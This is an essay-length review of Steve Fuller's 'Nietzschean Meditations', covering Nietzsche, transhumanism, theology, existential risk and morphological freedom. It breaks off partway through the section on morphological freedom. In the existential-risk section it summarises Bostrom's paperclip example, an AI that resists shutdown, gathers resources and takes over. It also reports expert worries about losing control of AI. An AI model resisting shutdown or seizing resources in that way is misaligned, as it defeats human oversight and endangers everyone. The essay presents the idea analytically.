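# Steve Fuller's Nietzschean Meditations (2019): Nietzsche, human enhancement, AI and death

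## The book and the Nietzsche it draws on

Steve Fuller is an American philosopher and sociologist who holds the Auguste Comte chair in social epistemology at the University of Warwick. Social epistemology is the study of how societies produce and organise knowledge. Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and has written more than twenty books, including three between 2011 and 2014 on what he calls "Humanity 2.0", the human being as science and technology may remake it.

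Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations* came out in December 2019 as the first volume of Posthuman Studies, a series that the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner edits for the Swiss publisher Schwabe. The introduction leads from Nietzsche to transhumanism, and the first chapter discusses what transhumanism is. The second covers its politics, including morphological freedom, the claimed right to take whatever form one chooses. The third covers death, for which Fuller proposes an economics called necronomics. The book ends with two short conclusions, "one light and one heavy".

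Four reviews are useful for judging the book. Des Hewitt, a former student of Fuller's who discloses the connection, praised it as original and prescient in *Meditations on a Theme*, published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in March 2020. In *Blank and Pitiless* (Issues in Science and Technology, Fall 2020), Robert Frodeman found the account brilliant in places but the project ruinous, because its success would end humanity. In the June 2021 issue of Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith, Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, recommended the book to Christians as a sober critique of transhumanism. In *Zombie Epistemology*, a two-part review also published by the Collective that month, William Lynch, a historian at Wayne State University, rejected the whole programme as no less a leap of faith than belief in God.

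Both hostile reviewers had already written on the subject. Frodeman had written a book on transhumanism in which, according to Waters (2020), late moderns have become thoughtless consumers of the latest gadget. Lynch had attacked Fuller's theology of a "divine spark" in *Social Epistemology Transformed* (2016).

### Transhumanism, posthumanism and the body

Transhumanism is the project of using science and technology to extend the capacities that set humans apart from other animals. According to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley brought the word into use in 1957 to name the belief that humanity can transcend itself. Fuller uses "posthumanism" for the opposite view, that humans should lose their privileged place among living things. Other writers, including Bostrom and Sorgner, call the enhanced being that transhumanism would eventually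 produce "the posthuman", so a person can want to become posthuman without being a posthumanist in Fuller's sense.

Transhumanists disagree about how to extend human powers. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist, wants people to live indefinitely in the biological bodies they were born with. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist, wants to leave biology behind by moving minds from brains into computers (mind uploading). Fuller calls these projects "completely contrary" in a June 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, where he discusses the book's argument at length. Fuller thinks the two projects are grouped together because the same people attack both, and because both men treat the body as a platform for extending human powers, though they disagree about which platform is best.

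Fuller traces the split to two old answers to the question of what a human is. On one, being human is largely a matter of having human senses and a human body, so de Grey's plan keeps what matters. The other, which Fuller says prevailed from the Greeks until about the eighteenth century, is that "human" mainly named a set of properties that upright apes might acquire through education and training. On that older view, the body was always the resistant material, and Kurzweil's plan starts to make sense.

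Each plan could also defeat its own purpose. Once minds run better in silicon, there is no obvious reason to keep biological humans going. If people never die and have perfect memories, there may be no new generations, which Fuller argues are the source of radically new ideas. Frodeman thinks Fuller doesn't care which route wins, as long as humans become divine. That seems about right, since in the interview Fuller criticizes both routes and gives up neither. No particular technology can therefore unify the book, so Fuller uses Nietzsche to do it.

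### The argument from Nietzsche

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a German classicist who left his university post in bad health and wrote most of his philosophy on a pension. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Fuller draws on Nietzsche in four steps.

1. Early modern scientists, Isaac Newton among them, believed that God had made humans in his own image. That belief encouraged them to think that they could fathom creation, and it drove the research.
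2. The research led to Charles Darwin, whose theory made humans one animal among others.
3. Nobody can appeal to God against this result, because belief in God has gone as well. God, in Nietzsche's phrase, is dead.
4. Whoever still wants humans to be exceptional must therefore make them so, with science, industry and a new morality, and the attempt may well fail and kill the people who make it.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Someone could accept those three and settle for being an animal, as Fuller's posthumanists do, or despair, as he thinks Arthur Schopenhauer did. In Fuller's account, Nietzsche takes the fourth step because he is "not going to put up with it".

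As history, the first three steps match Nietzsche's own books fairly well. In section 37 of *The Gay Science* (1882), he lists three errors that had promoted science in recent centuries. One is the hope of understanding God's goodness and wisdom through science, which he calls the chief motive of great Englishmen like Newton. In section 357, from the part he added in 1887, he argues that Christian truthfulness was refined over the centuries into a scientific conscience, which ended belief in the Christian God. In section 125, a madman tells unbelievers in a marketplace that they have killed God without noticing what they have done, and wonders whether they must become gods themselves to seem worthy of the deed. By section 343, the dread has turned into cheerfulness, and Nietzsche describes the sea as open again. Darwin's role matches less well, because Nietzsche mostly quarrels with him and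 does not give him the decisive part he has in Fuller's version.

The fourth step belongs to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), whose hero comes down from a mountain to announce the Übermensch, the being who overcomes the present human condition. In the translation that Bostrom quotes, Zarathustra says, "Man is something that shall be overcome." Sorgner explains in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism* (2009) that self-overcoming means a permanent effort to become stronger in every respect in which a human being can develop. Fuller's Nietzsche wants to overcome three things. The first is animal nature, which he wants to overcome literally, as de Grey and Kurzweil do. The second is the old moral and religious reasons for thinking humans special, which he considers false, and the third is the dread people feel once those reasons are gone.

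Zarathustra gives the speech to a crowd that has come to see a tightrope walker. He tells them that man is a rope over an abyss, tied between the animal and the Übermensch. The tightrope walker sets out, but a jester taunts him and leaps over him, and he falls. Mercer reports that Fuller takes the fall as a warning that the superman project is not guaranteed to end well.

The rest of the scene suits Fuller even better. The dying man fears that he has been little more than an animal taught to dance with blows and scraps of food. Zarathustra disagrees. He says that the man made danger his calling, that there is nothing contemptible in that, and that he will bury him with his own hands. This dignity requires neither success nor a divine origin. It is close to Fuller's proactionary principle, the rule that people should take risks for the sake of progress and repair the harm afterwards, although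 the tightrope walker risks only his own life.

Other parts of *Zarathustra* fit less well. Zarathustra begs the same crowd to stay faithful to the earth and to distrust anyone who offers hopes beyond it, and in a later speech he says the soul is only a word for something about the body. This conflicts with Kurzweil's hope of uploading the mind to a computer, though not with de Grey's plan to extend life by repairing the body.

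Fuller knowingly chooses one reading of Nietzsche over another. He says that before the First World War, readers mostly saw Nietzsche as bold, realistic and forward-looking. The Nazis then adopted the Übermensch as their own, and after 1945 the dominant reading became a backward-looking one, concerned with where moral ideas came from. Fuller holds Martin Heidegger largely responsible for the change and names Michel Foucault as a thinker influenced by the later reading. Fuller is still interested in Nietzsche as "a futurist who was unafraid to confront the puzzlement and even suffering" (p. 10, quoted in Mercer).

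This is understandable, since an inquiry into the origins of morality gives nobody a reason to build anything. But the inquiry was Nietzsche's own, not an invention of post-war readers. He published *On the Genealogy of Morality* in 1887, after *Zarathustra*. The earlier period was also less innocent than Mercer suggests when he says that the superior man was not yet a racially tinged idea. In those same decades, as Bostrom recounts, racists and progressives alike worried about the quality of the human stock, and the United States began sterilising people under eugenics laws.

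### Failed gods

On page 17, Fuller suggests that Nietzsche might say, "We are not superior animals but failed gods" (quoted by Mercer). The idea comes from Augustine of Hippo (354–430), who made original sin a central Christian doctrine. It holds that Adam's disobedience damaged human nature and that everyone since inherits the damage at birth. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Fuller concludes from this that humans began as gods, became animals when they were expelled from Eden, and still have a divine ambition that is bumbling and possibly fatal. In an essay for *A debate between Steve Fuller and Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti* (2019), he adds that, in the Bible's account, humanity became a distinct species only after the Fall, as a demotion.

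In *The City of God*, Augustine describes the first humans as good creatures made in God's image, whose sin was pride, the wish to be like gods independently of God. Fuller goes further than Augustine by treating the godlike status that tempted them as a birthright humans have lost.

Nietzsche shares the ambition to become more than human, but he is also an awkward source for the idea that humans fell from a higher state. In section 109 of *The Gay Science* he asks when people will finish taking God out of nature and start to make humanity natural again. Zarathustra says that humans came up from worms and apes. He admits to some envy, asking how he could bear not to be a god if there were gods, but he concludes from this that there are none. He tells his followers that they cannot create a god but could well create the Übermensch.

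Fuller also makes an argument that doesn't rely on scripture. In the interview, he says that a Darwinian animal lives in balance with its surroundings and reproduces generation after generation without exhausting them. Humans build spaceships, try to upload their minds and alter the planet. "This is not the way an animal thinks," he concludes. He argues that only a would-be god behaves like this, and he challenges any evolutionary psychologist to explain the behavior.

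The premise is wrong about Darwin, and Fuller himself has explained why. In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (2016), an earlier reply to Lynch, he describes natural selection as Thomas Malthus's theory of population pressure with God's hand removed. Under population pressure, organisms breed beyond the limits of their environment and many die, so they do not keep a prudent balance. Nietzsche would have objected for a different reason. He thought the struggle for mere existence was a marginal case, as Sorgner notes, and in section 349 of *The Gay Science* he takes the expansion of power to be the basic drive of life. If so, overreaching shows that humans are alive and is not evidence of a divine origin.

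Lynch responds to something like this challenge. He suggests that an unusually long childhood gave humans time to learn from one another and to play, and that science later reworked the inborn habits of a highly social animal. His story is a sketch, but that is enough to counter Fuller's claim that no such story could make sense. Fuller's remaining claim is about motives. He argues that people who thought themselves godlike attempted things that others would not have tried, which is quite plausible.

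Mercer reports that Fuller sorts today's transhumanists by ancient heresy. Pelagius, a monk active around the year 400, denied that Adam's sin had corrupted his descendants and taught that people can live rightly by their own will. De Grey resembles him in trusting human nature as it stands and working to perfect it. Arius, a priest in Alexandria in the early fourth century, taught that the Father had created the Son, who was therefore not God in the full and eternal sense. The link to Kurzweil is less obvious. On page 47 Fuller writes that the Arian "supposes that humans 'always already' possess divine capacities", some of them still undiscovered. Fuller presumably reasons that if Christ was a creature and still rose to divinity, other creatures might follow. In Kurzweil's case the divine part is consciousness, which leaves the body. Fuller's description of Arius is loose, since Arius did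 not teach that everyone is secretly divine.

Two reviewers disagree about how Fuller thinks humans, as failed gods, can regain their standing. According to Mercer, Fuller says that people cannot do it alone and that it comes as a gift of God's grace. According to Frodeman, he proposes a theology in which "humans become gods via our own efforts". The old word for becoming godlike is theosis, and *The Singularity*, an essay in the journal Cosmos and History, traces the idea from St Paul and Luther to Kurzweil.

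Mercer can cite the 2016 reply, where each generation must lighten the burden of original sin although "only God's Grace determines success", but Fuller is describing the views of John Calvin and his followers there. He concludes from them that lasting misery gives people a reason to keep working. Frodeman can cite the debate with Tanzella-Nitti, in which Jesus "summoned humanly available resources to achieve superhuman ends", and the interview, where God's death means that "we have to take things into our own hands".

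The best evidence is a passage on page 34 of the book, which Mercer quotes. Fuller writes that faith in providence is the belief that God "will always provide what we need to know to improve our position", and that people have to work out for themselves what that is. People do the work, but whether they succeed is not wholly up to them. Grace, like the abyss under Nietzsche's rope, means that success is not guaranteed. Frodeman is more accurate about who does the work, but he leaves out the uncertainty. Mercer includes the uncertainty but makes it sound like ordinary Christian hope, which is hard to reconcile with Hewitt's report that Fuller, his former teacher, is an atheist who believes that humans have souls.

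### How much weight Nietzsche can bear

Philosophers were debating whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of transhumanism well before Fuller's book. Bostrom saw only "surface-level similarities" between the two, while Sorgner, who later edited the series that includes Fuller's book, saw deep ones.

One disagreement between Bostrom and Sorgner concerns technology. Bostrom writes that Nietzsche had in mind "soaring personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals", not a technical remaking of the body. Sorgner grants that Nietzsche names no technological means and puts his hopes mainly in education. But he replies that Nietzsche never ruled technology out, prized science and courage, and might have accepted genetic engineering if it can be seen as a kind of education. This argument is thin, because Nietzsche's silence about technology is compatible with many different views of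 it.

Sorgner's case is stronger on species. Nietzsche thought no species was permanent, and on Sorgner's reading he expected that "higher humans" such as Goethe, if there were enough of them, might give rise to a new species in a single step. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary similarly saw "transhumans" as the link to a coming posthumanity. Bostrom's posthuman does not fit this picture, as Sorgner admits, because Bostrom means a condition that a person now living might grow into. Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, also asks whether Nietzsche at some stages considered the idea of a higher species, so this part of the case remains open.

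The sceptics have the stronger case on values, and the case for Nietzsche as an ancestor of mainstream transhumanism is weak. Bostrom's transhumanism includes a concern for individual liberty and everyone's welfare, and he places it at least as close to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche. Nyholm, in *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, points out that Nietzsche opposed Mill outright. He adds that Bostrom seems to hold certain values firmly, whereas Nietzsche thought that values depend on who is doing the valuing, and he suspects that the gap is wider than Sorgner allows. Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, also sides with Bostrom. Bohan tried to reconcile the camps but found little more than surface similarities.

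Fuller does not need to win that argument. Sorgner also observes that transhumanists rarely explain why anyone should want posthumans at all, whereas Nietzsche offered the Übermensch as "the meaning of the earth", a purpose for people who no longer expect an afterlife. Fuller wants something similar from Nietzsche, a reason to carry on and a way of facing failure.

Equality is harder to reconcile with Nietzsche. Fuller's politics aims at a republic of equals, but Zarathustra, in his speech on the tarantulas, does not want to be confused with the preachers of equality. On page 198, in a line that Lynch quotes, Fuller tells his fellow transhumanists that to them "ordinary people are zombies", people whose low expectations of life are self-fulfilling. Zarathustra describes a similar figure, the "last man", who has stopped striving and thinks he has invented happiness. Fuller can therefore draw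 on Nietzsche for the scorn, but he needs another source for the equality.

Frodeman thinks that the Nietzsche references are "only scene setting". The table of contents tends to support this, since Nietzsche's name appears in the title of the introduction but in no chapter or section title after it. Fuller had himself said in his first sentence that the book is for Nietzsche and not about him, and he told the FUTURES Podcast that he did not want the Nietzsche scholars "breathing down my neck". Frodeman's complaint is accurate but not very damaging. It does mean that the programme's content has to come from sources other than Nietzsche, above all an account of which human qualities are worth extending.

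Frodeman criticizes Fuller more strongly on this point. Fuller defines transhumanism as "the indefinite projection" of whatever most plainly sets humans apart from the rest of nature, but never says which qualities he means. Frodeman suspects that Fuller means the ability to manipulate the world through science and technology, which Frodeman considers the only thing in which animals cannot match humans. On that reading, transhumanism treats the human being as a toolmaker and leaves out honesty, empathy and kindness.

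In the interview Fuller does give a list: greater consciousness, rationality and control over things, and a fuller understanding of the environment than any other animal has. This answers the charge of vagueness but largely confirms the other charge, because nothing on the list concerns how people treat each other. The omission looks deliberate. Fuller wrote in the 2016 reply that compassion "is not a virtue in itself", while explaining a strand of Protestant thought that he clearly finds congenial.

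Fuller also says that humans have a capacity that toolmaking does not cover: they can overturn their whole way of seeing the world, while other animals are traditionally thought to keep the one they have. This is the most attractive item he offers, and the one that enhancement puts most at risk, because he says it depends on new people arriving who do not remember the old world.

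## Why Fuller treats existential risk from AI as an opportunity

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. Unlike Nietzsche's tightrope walker, who risks only his own life, anyone who takes an existential risk imposes it on everyone else. Fuller's book has a section titled "Existential risk as the higher moral evasion". Its argument is reconstructed here from two essays he wrote in 2015 and 2016 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, and from the 2020 FUTURES Podcast interview. The book may put some of it differently.

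In the interview, Fuller complains that transhumanists mostly think about individuals, and that when they do think about society, they only come up with existential risk. He would rather they worked out how to keep enhancement from widening inequality, which he thinks will require some kind of welfare state. Focusing on a threat that faces everyone equally lets them skip that question, which seems to be what he means by "evasion". He also accuses Bostrom of talking "from both sides of his mouth" by supporting superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), warning that it will destroy us, and asking for money to start an institute. This is a criticism of Bostrom's motives, and he could be right about the danger even if Fuller is right about them.

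Fuller's own view starts from a contrast between two principles. Under the precautionary principle, people should hold back an innovation while it may cause grave harm, and so they treat uncertainty as a threat. Fuller traced this principle to the Hippocratic Oath when he talked to Revkin in *Meet "Death of Science" author John Horgan and Steve Fuller*. Under the proactionary principle, people take the risk and repair the harm afterwards, treating uncertainty as an opportunity, as entrepreneurs do. The transhumanist Max More coined the name, and Fuller and Veronika Lipinska built a political programme on the principle in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014).

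Fuller's version of the precautionary principle is stricter than some official ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The proactionary principle assumes that someone will survive to repair the damage.

### Bostrom's case

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Burton also starts from this definition in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*. Under it, a war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if it killed no one. Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for such risks, because there would be no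 chance to try again after a failure.

Nick Bostrom's best-known example, which he gave in 2003 and developed in *Superintelligence* (2014), is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It could always use more matter and energy to do this, and it would make fewer paper clips if it were switched off. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore resist interference, gather resources and turn first the Earth and then much of space into paper clips and factories, without needing to hate anyone. The example illustrates the claims that an extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

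Fuller reports the machine's indifference fairly, but he finds the approach "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". In the 2016 IEET essay he compares it to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. The comparison doesn't fit, because Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He may have been badly wrong, but a one-in-four chance is high enough to worry about without relying on an enormous stake.

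Bostrom also wants much of what Fuller wants. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that humanity loses 10^29 potential lives for every second it delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies with computer-generated minds. Thomas leaves out that *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper containing this estimate, argues for reducing existential risk over hurrying. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

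### Whether people could kill everyone

Fuller's most direct reply, in the 2016 essay, is that humans are "not so powerful" as to create a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity. He gives no evidence for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in the interview that we "might bumble our way into extinction".

Fuller may well be right about nuclear war, since some people would probably survive even a very large one. Frodeman, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Fuller ignores how the scale of technology has changed. He says the atom bomb gave people the means to destroy humanity, and he adds the example of "gray goo", a mass of self-replicating nanomachines that eats all living matter. Gray goo is a poor example, because Eric Drexler, who introduced the idea in 1986, later argued that useful nanotechnology would not need free-living replicators. But Frodeman's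 main point, that no later benefit can make up for a total loss, still holds.

Superintelligence is also a harder case for Fuller than a bomb. A bomb does its damage once, and people on a remote island can wait for the fallout to settle. The AI in Bostrom's example would keep doing damage and would eventually take over the island too.

Many people who work on AI now reject Fuller's premise. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, quoted by Brookings, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said this was not an "unreasonable estimate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,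 has called for a global slowdown in AI development. In a March 2023 open letter, also quoted by Brookings, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Permanent loss of control would count as existential in Bostrom's sense even if humans survived.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), however, disputes the reasoning that leads from self-improving AI to superintelligence and then to human extinction, though its evidence ends in 2025. Open Humanities asks whether the alarm is connected to Anthropic and OpenAI preparing to go public, which is close to Fuller's suspicion of Bostrom. Expert worry doesn't prove that AI could kill everyone, but it means Fuller needs to support a claim that he only asserts.

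### Whether the survivors would recover

Fuller next claims that people are strong enough to recover from their errors. He borrows an idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued that countries that industrialised late could do so faster because they could learn from the pioneers without repeating every step. Fuller thinks humanity after a catastrophe would have the same advantage over humanity before it.

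The analogy leaves out an important advantage of late industrialisers, which could buy machines, borrow money and hire engineers from countries that were still functioning. After a global collapse, only the ruins and libraries of such countries would remain.

Another of Lynch's reasons for doubt is that industrial society grew on fossil fuels that may have no adequate replacement. He cites the geographer Vaclav Smil's finding that almost half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which is made using those fuels. A disaster that broke industry could therefore kill many more people than it hit directly, and survivors would find coal and oil harder to reach than their ancestors did. Lynch also thinks that mid-twentieth-century optimism was based on extrapolating from "exceptional and temporary" growth. If so, the speed of past recoveries from disaster is a poor guide to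 future ones.

This worry is serious but not decisive. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes existential risk as seriously as Bostrom does, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even from losing the great majority of its people, although he too worries about using up the accessible coal. Fuller's optimism about recovery is defensible as long as a reasonable number of people survive.

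OpenAI is relying on a similar approach. *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wants to release weaker systems first and learn from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. This is the proactionary principle with a safeguard, and it works only if early mistakes are small and resemble the later, larger ones.

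### Half of humanity or all of it

In the 2015 essay Fuller says that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than to kill everyone. He is almost certainly right, but it doesn't follow that the partial catastrophe deserves more attention.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Killing the last 1% would also prevent everything their descendants might have done.

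To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe that kills half of the world's eight billion people is a hundred times as likely as extinction, and that the survivors recover fully. If only people now alive count, the partial catastrophe is fifty times as bad in expectation. But if extinction would also prevent the existence of a thousand times as many people as are alive today, and losing them counts fully, extinction is about twenty times as bad in expectation.

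Philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss to anyone. Thomas also warns that such enormous numbers can make wars and genocides look trivial. But Fuller cannot easily dismiss the loss of future generations to extinction. He says in the interview that transhumanism has to be worthwhile for them even if its supporters never benefit, and he relies on them for radically new ideas.

### Herman Kahn and the day after Doomsday

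Fuller's favourite model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Kahn asked how a society might rebuild after a nuclear war. Fuller describes a war that kills 25–50% of the world's population, and takes from Kahn the lesson that people should start developing the technologies they would need afterwards now. If the war never comes, they still have the technologies. "We win even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens," he writes.

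Kahn's own figures were for the United States. A table in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) lists possible deaths from two million to 160 million, in a country of about 180 million, and estimates that the economy would take between one year and a century to recover. The deaths of a quarter to a half of Americans would put recovery at roughly 20 to 50 years or a little more. Fuller seems to have applied this national calculation to the whole world, where there would be no undamaged countries to help.

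In the same book, Kahn also imagines a "Doomsday Machine" that could kill everyone and that a computer would set off automatically if an enemy attacked. He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and do so too automatically. So even Kahn, whom Fuller calls "a true proactionary thinker", made an exception for the risk of total destruction.

Fuller's main historical example is the internet, which he says the United States developed so that communications would survive a nuclear attack. Fuller conflates two projects. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a network that could keep working after an attack, but nobody built it. The ARPANET, the internet's direct ancestor, began in 1969. Its designers drew on Baran's work, and later engineers wanted the network to keep running when parts of it failed. But the Defense Department's research agency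 funded it so that scientists at different sites could share expensive computers, not so that communications would survive a nuclear attack.

Baran's project wouldn't support Fuller much even if the government had built it, because its purpose was prevention. Baran wanted American commanders to be able to retaliate after a first strike, so that nobody would be tempted to launch one. Fuller contrasts Kahn's planning with "unilateral nuclear disarmament", which is the least popular form of prevention. Governments tried deterrence, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and arms treaties, and they were lucky more than once. Fuller's claim that "we did largely follow Kahn's advice" is misleading, because Congress never paid for civil defence on the scale that Kahn wanted.

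He goes further in the 2015 essay and says Kahn's projections provided grounds for racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments in the 1960s. The civil rights and disability movements are much better explanations for these changes.

A more modest version of the claim is true. Military spending greatly helped Silicon Valley grow, and the Minuteman missile programme was a major early buyer of integrated circuits. But the Pentagon bought them for weapons, not for rebuilding after a war.

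Fuller's practical advice is better than his history. He borrows archaeology's distinction between reliable tools, which their makers overdesign to withstand every expected stress, and maintainable tools, which users can easily repair when something unexpected happens. He wants societies to be maintainable. He also proposes that social scientists show experts and ordinary people various disasters and ask what they would most need to preserve, so that innovation policy can start from the answers. Societies can do all this while still trying to prevent the disasters, but it would not help if a disaster killed everyone.

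### Merging with machines and learning to like it

In the 2015 essay, Fuller asks, "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" He thinks Bostrom can set humans against superintelligence only by drawing a sharp line between them, even though people are already merging with their machines. He says Bostrom refuses to consider that being human might depend only contingently on the body of *Homo sapiens*.

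That is wrong about Bostrom, who spends part of *Superintelligence* on copying human brains into computers, improving biological intelligence and connecting brains to machines. He doubts that brain implants will be the main route to superintelligence, because surgery is dangerous and healthy people can get most of the benefit from a screen. Fuller disagrees. According to Lynch, the book suggests that brain-computer interfaces may be more efficient than fully digital AI. If people kept pace with AI by merging with it, the conflict in the paper-clip example would be less stark. But someone would still have to make sure the merging happened before a separate system became too powerful.

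In FUTURES Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (November 2025), Fuller made the related point that generative AI is not "some foreign entity" eating our minds, because people have fed it their own work. He estimates that about 80% of academic publications go largely unread or uncited, and hopes that AI will find what scholars have overlooked. Finding overlooked work is a good reason to use AI in research. But AI's training on human writing is little reassurance about control, because a system trained this way can still end up with goals that no human intended.

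In the 2015 essay, Fuller says the main danger is "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want the world they think is most likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. The social theorist Jon Elster popularised the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Fuller's version, people reorganise their lives around a new technology whose costs and benefits nobody can calculate, and the next generation has values that make the change look good.

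Fuller calls this process "our primary existential risk", yet he also says that success in facing such a risk largely depends on whether people have changed their values enough to approve of the result. When the interviewer asked whether society would recover through adaptive preference formation, Fuller answered, "Well, yes." He told Revkin that future people will take whatever they are born into as their baseline for a good life.

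Adapting to the outcome is too easy a solution to existential risk, because almost any outcome would pass if only those who had adapted to it could judge. Fuller admits that people who died in the transition, or formed their values before it, might disagree. Adaptation also can't solve extinction, which would leave nobody to adapt. It is a real danger in itself, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk already includes it, since a humanity that had settled contentedly for a small part of what it could have been would have permanently lost its potential.

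### Who takes the risks

Frodeman's other objection is about the people whom progress harms. Proactionaries argue that the industrial revolution harmed many people but was worth it in hindsight. He replies that the mill workers would hardly have agreed to be martyrs for the pleasure of later generations. Frodeman writes that Fuller is comfortable with Hegel's picture of history as a slaughter bench, but that Fuller is not the one being harmed.

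Fuller answers in the interview that he expects "a lot of carnage along the way" if researchers run riskier experiments with life-extending drugs or animal organs, and that transhumanists should admit this and take the risks themselves. He wants a greater sense of self-sacrifice and less talk of breakthroughs within the speaker's own lifetime. Lynch's rule, "Let those who believe do the work," is similar, although Lynch argues from the opposite side.

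This is a good reply for medical experiments. In 2021, for example, British researchers deliberately infected a few dozen young volunteers with the coronavirus. But Fuller's argument also covers people who didn't volunteer, such as the mill workers. Later in the interview he praises the "self-sacrifice and sacrificing of others" in the history of science, and says that "we need to recover that kind of spirit".

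The reply also fails for superintelligence, because nobody can volunteer for that risk without exposing others to it. If an AI company makes a mistake, the harm reaches people who have never heard of the company.

Fuller came close to conceding this when a listener asked whether any technology deserves precaution, and gave deadlier bioweapons as an example. He said he didn't want them, that the same biology has good uses, and that an international agreement to stop building certain weapons might be one approach if every country signed. Most countries have banned biological weapons since the 1970s, under a treaty with weak enforcement. Once Fuller allows a ban on one technology that could kill vast numbers of people, he needs to explain why AI is different.

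### Up-wingers and down-wingers

Fuller expects attitudes to risk to replace the division between left and right. The terms for the new division, "up" and "down", come from F. M. Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030 and published *Upwingers* in 1973. As Thomas explains, FM-2030 thought that left and right were both "down", because both accepted the human predicament and tried only to improve life within it. Up-wingers accepted no predicament as permanent. Fuller and Lipinska turned this into a division within present politics, with proactionary transhumanists up and precautionary environmentalists down.

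In the interview, Fuller says left and right were at least fighting over the same thing, control of the state, and that the state has mattered less since the Cold War. Up-wingers think humans can go anywhere and do anything, while down-wingers think humanity will survive on Earth or not at all. He counts Greta Thunberg and Pope Francis among the down-wingers, and credits the Pope with seeing that environmental damage falls hardest on the poor. He admits that transhumanists often seem to think people should look out for themselves.

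Hewitt reports that the old division between left and right persists among both up-wingers and down-wingers. The down-wingers include community socialists such as Jeremy Corbyn and Bernie Sanders as well as traditionalists on the right. The up-wingers include right-wing libertarians and left-wing technocrats, and Fuller places himself with the technocrats, which fits his call for a welfare state. Because of this division, up-wingers still have to argue about who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, the questions Fuller accuses Bostrom's followers of evading.

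Thomas warns that up-wing politics is feeding right-wing techno-authoritarianism. He describes its influence on technology billionaires and the American government, and argues that the promise of escaping every limit lets the powerful avoid responsibility for the damage they leave behind. Fuller tries to avoid this outcome with a left-wing version, but in the interview he gives few details of how the burdens would be shared.

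Bostrom is also hard to place in the scheme. He wants humanity's descendants to settle other galaxies, which makes him an up-winger, and Thomas classifies him as one. But he also wants people to go slowly enough to survive, which Fuller treats as a down-wing attitude.

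## Who would count as human among enhanced people, animals and machines

Sharing out benefits and burdens will be harder if people can also change what they are. Transhumanists call the right to do so morphological freedom. Under it, anyone may take whatever form they choose, as long as they leave others the same right. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are free to do what they want within that limit. Transhumanists add the freedom to be whoever they want, as Fuller explains in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (2016), an article on the same theme as a section of the book.

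### From inherited status to chosen form

In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Fuller presents morphological freedom as the latest stage of liberalism. Before the late eighteenth century, birth largely decided whether someone was a peasant or a noble. Legal changes then let people settle their status by private contract, so a man could sell his labour in the city instead of inheriting his father's job. Since then people have struggled to move between other social categories, such as class and gender. Choosing a body, or doing without one, would be the endpoint of this development.

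Fuller's example is Martine Rothblatt, the American lawyer who founded the satellite radio company Sirius. She has had gender reassignment surgery, writes about the legal status of "mind clones", and works on transplanting animal organs into people. In 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig heart supplied by a subsidiary of her biotechnology company into a dying man. Fuller values her legal training because someone with several identities, some of them online, raises the question of who is responsible for what.

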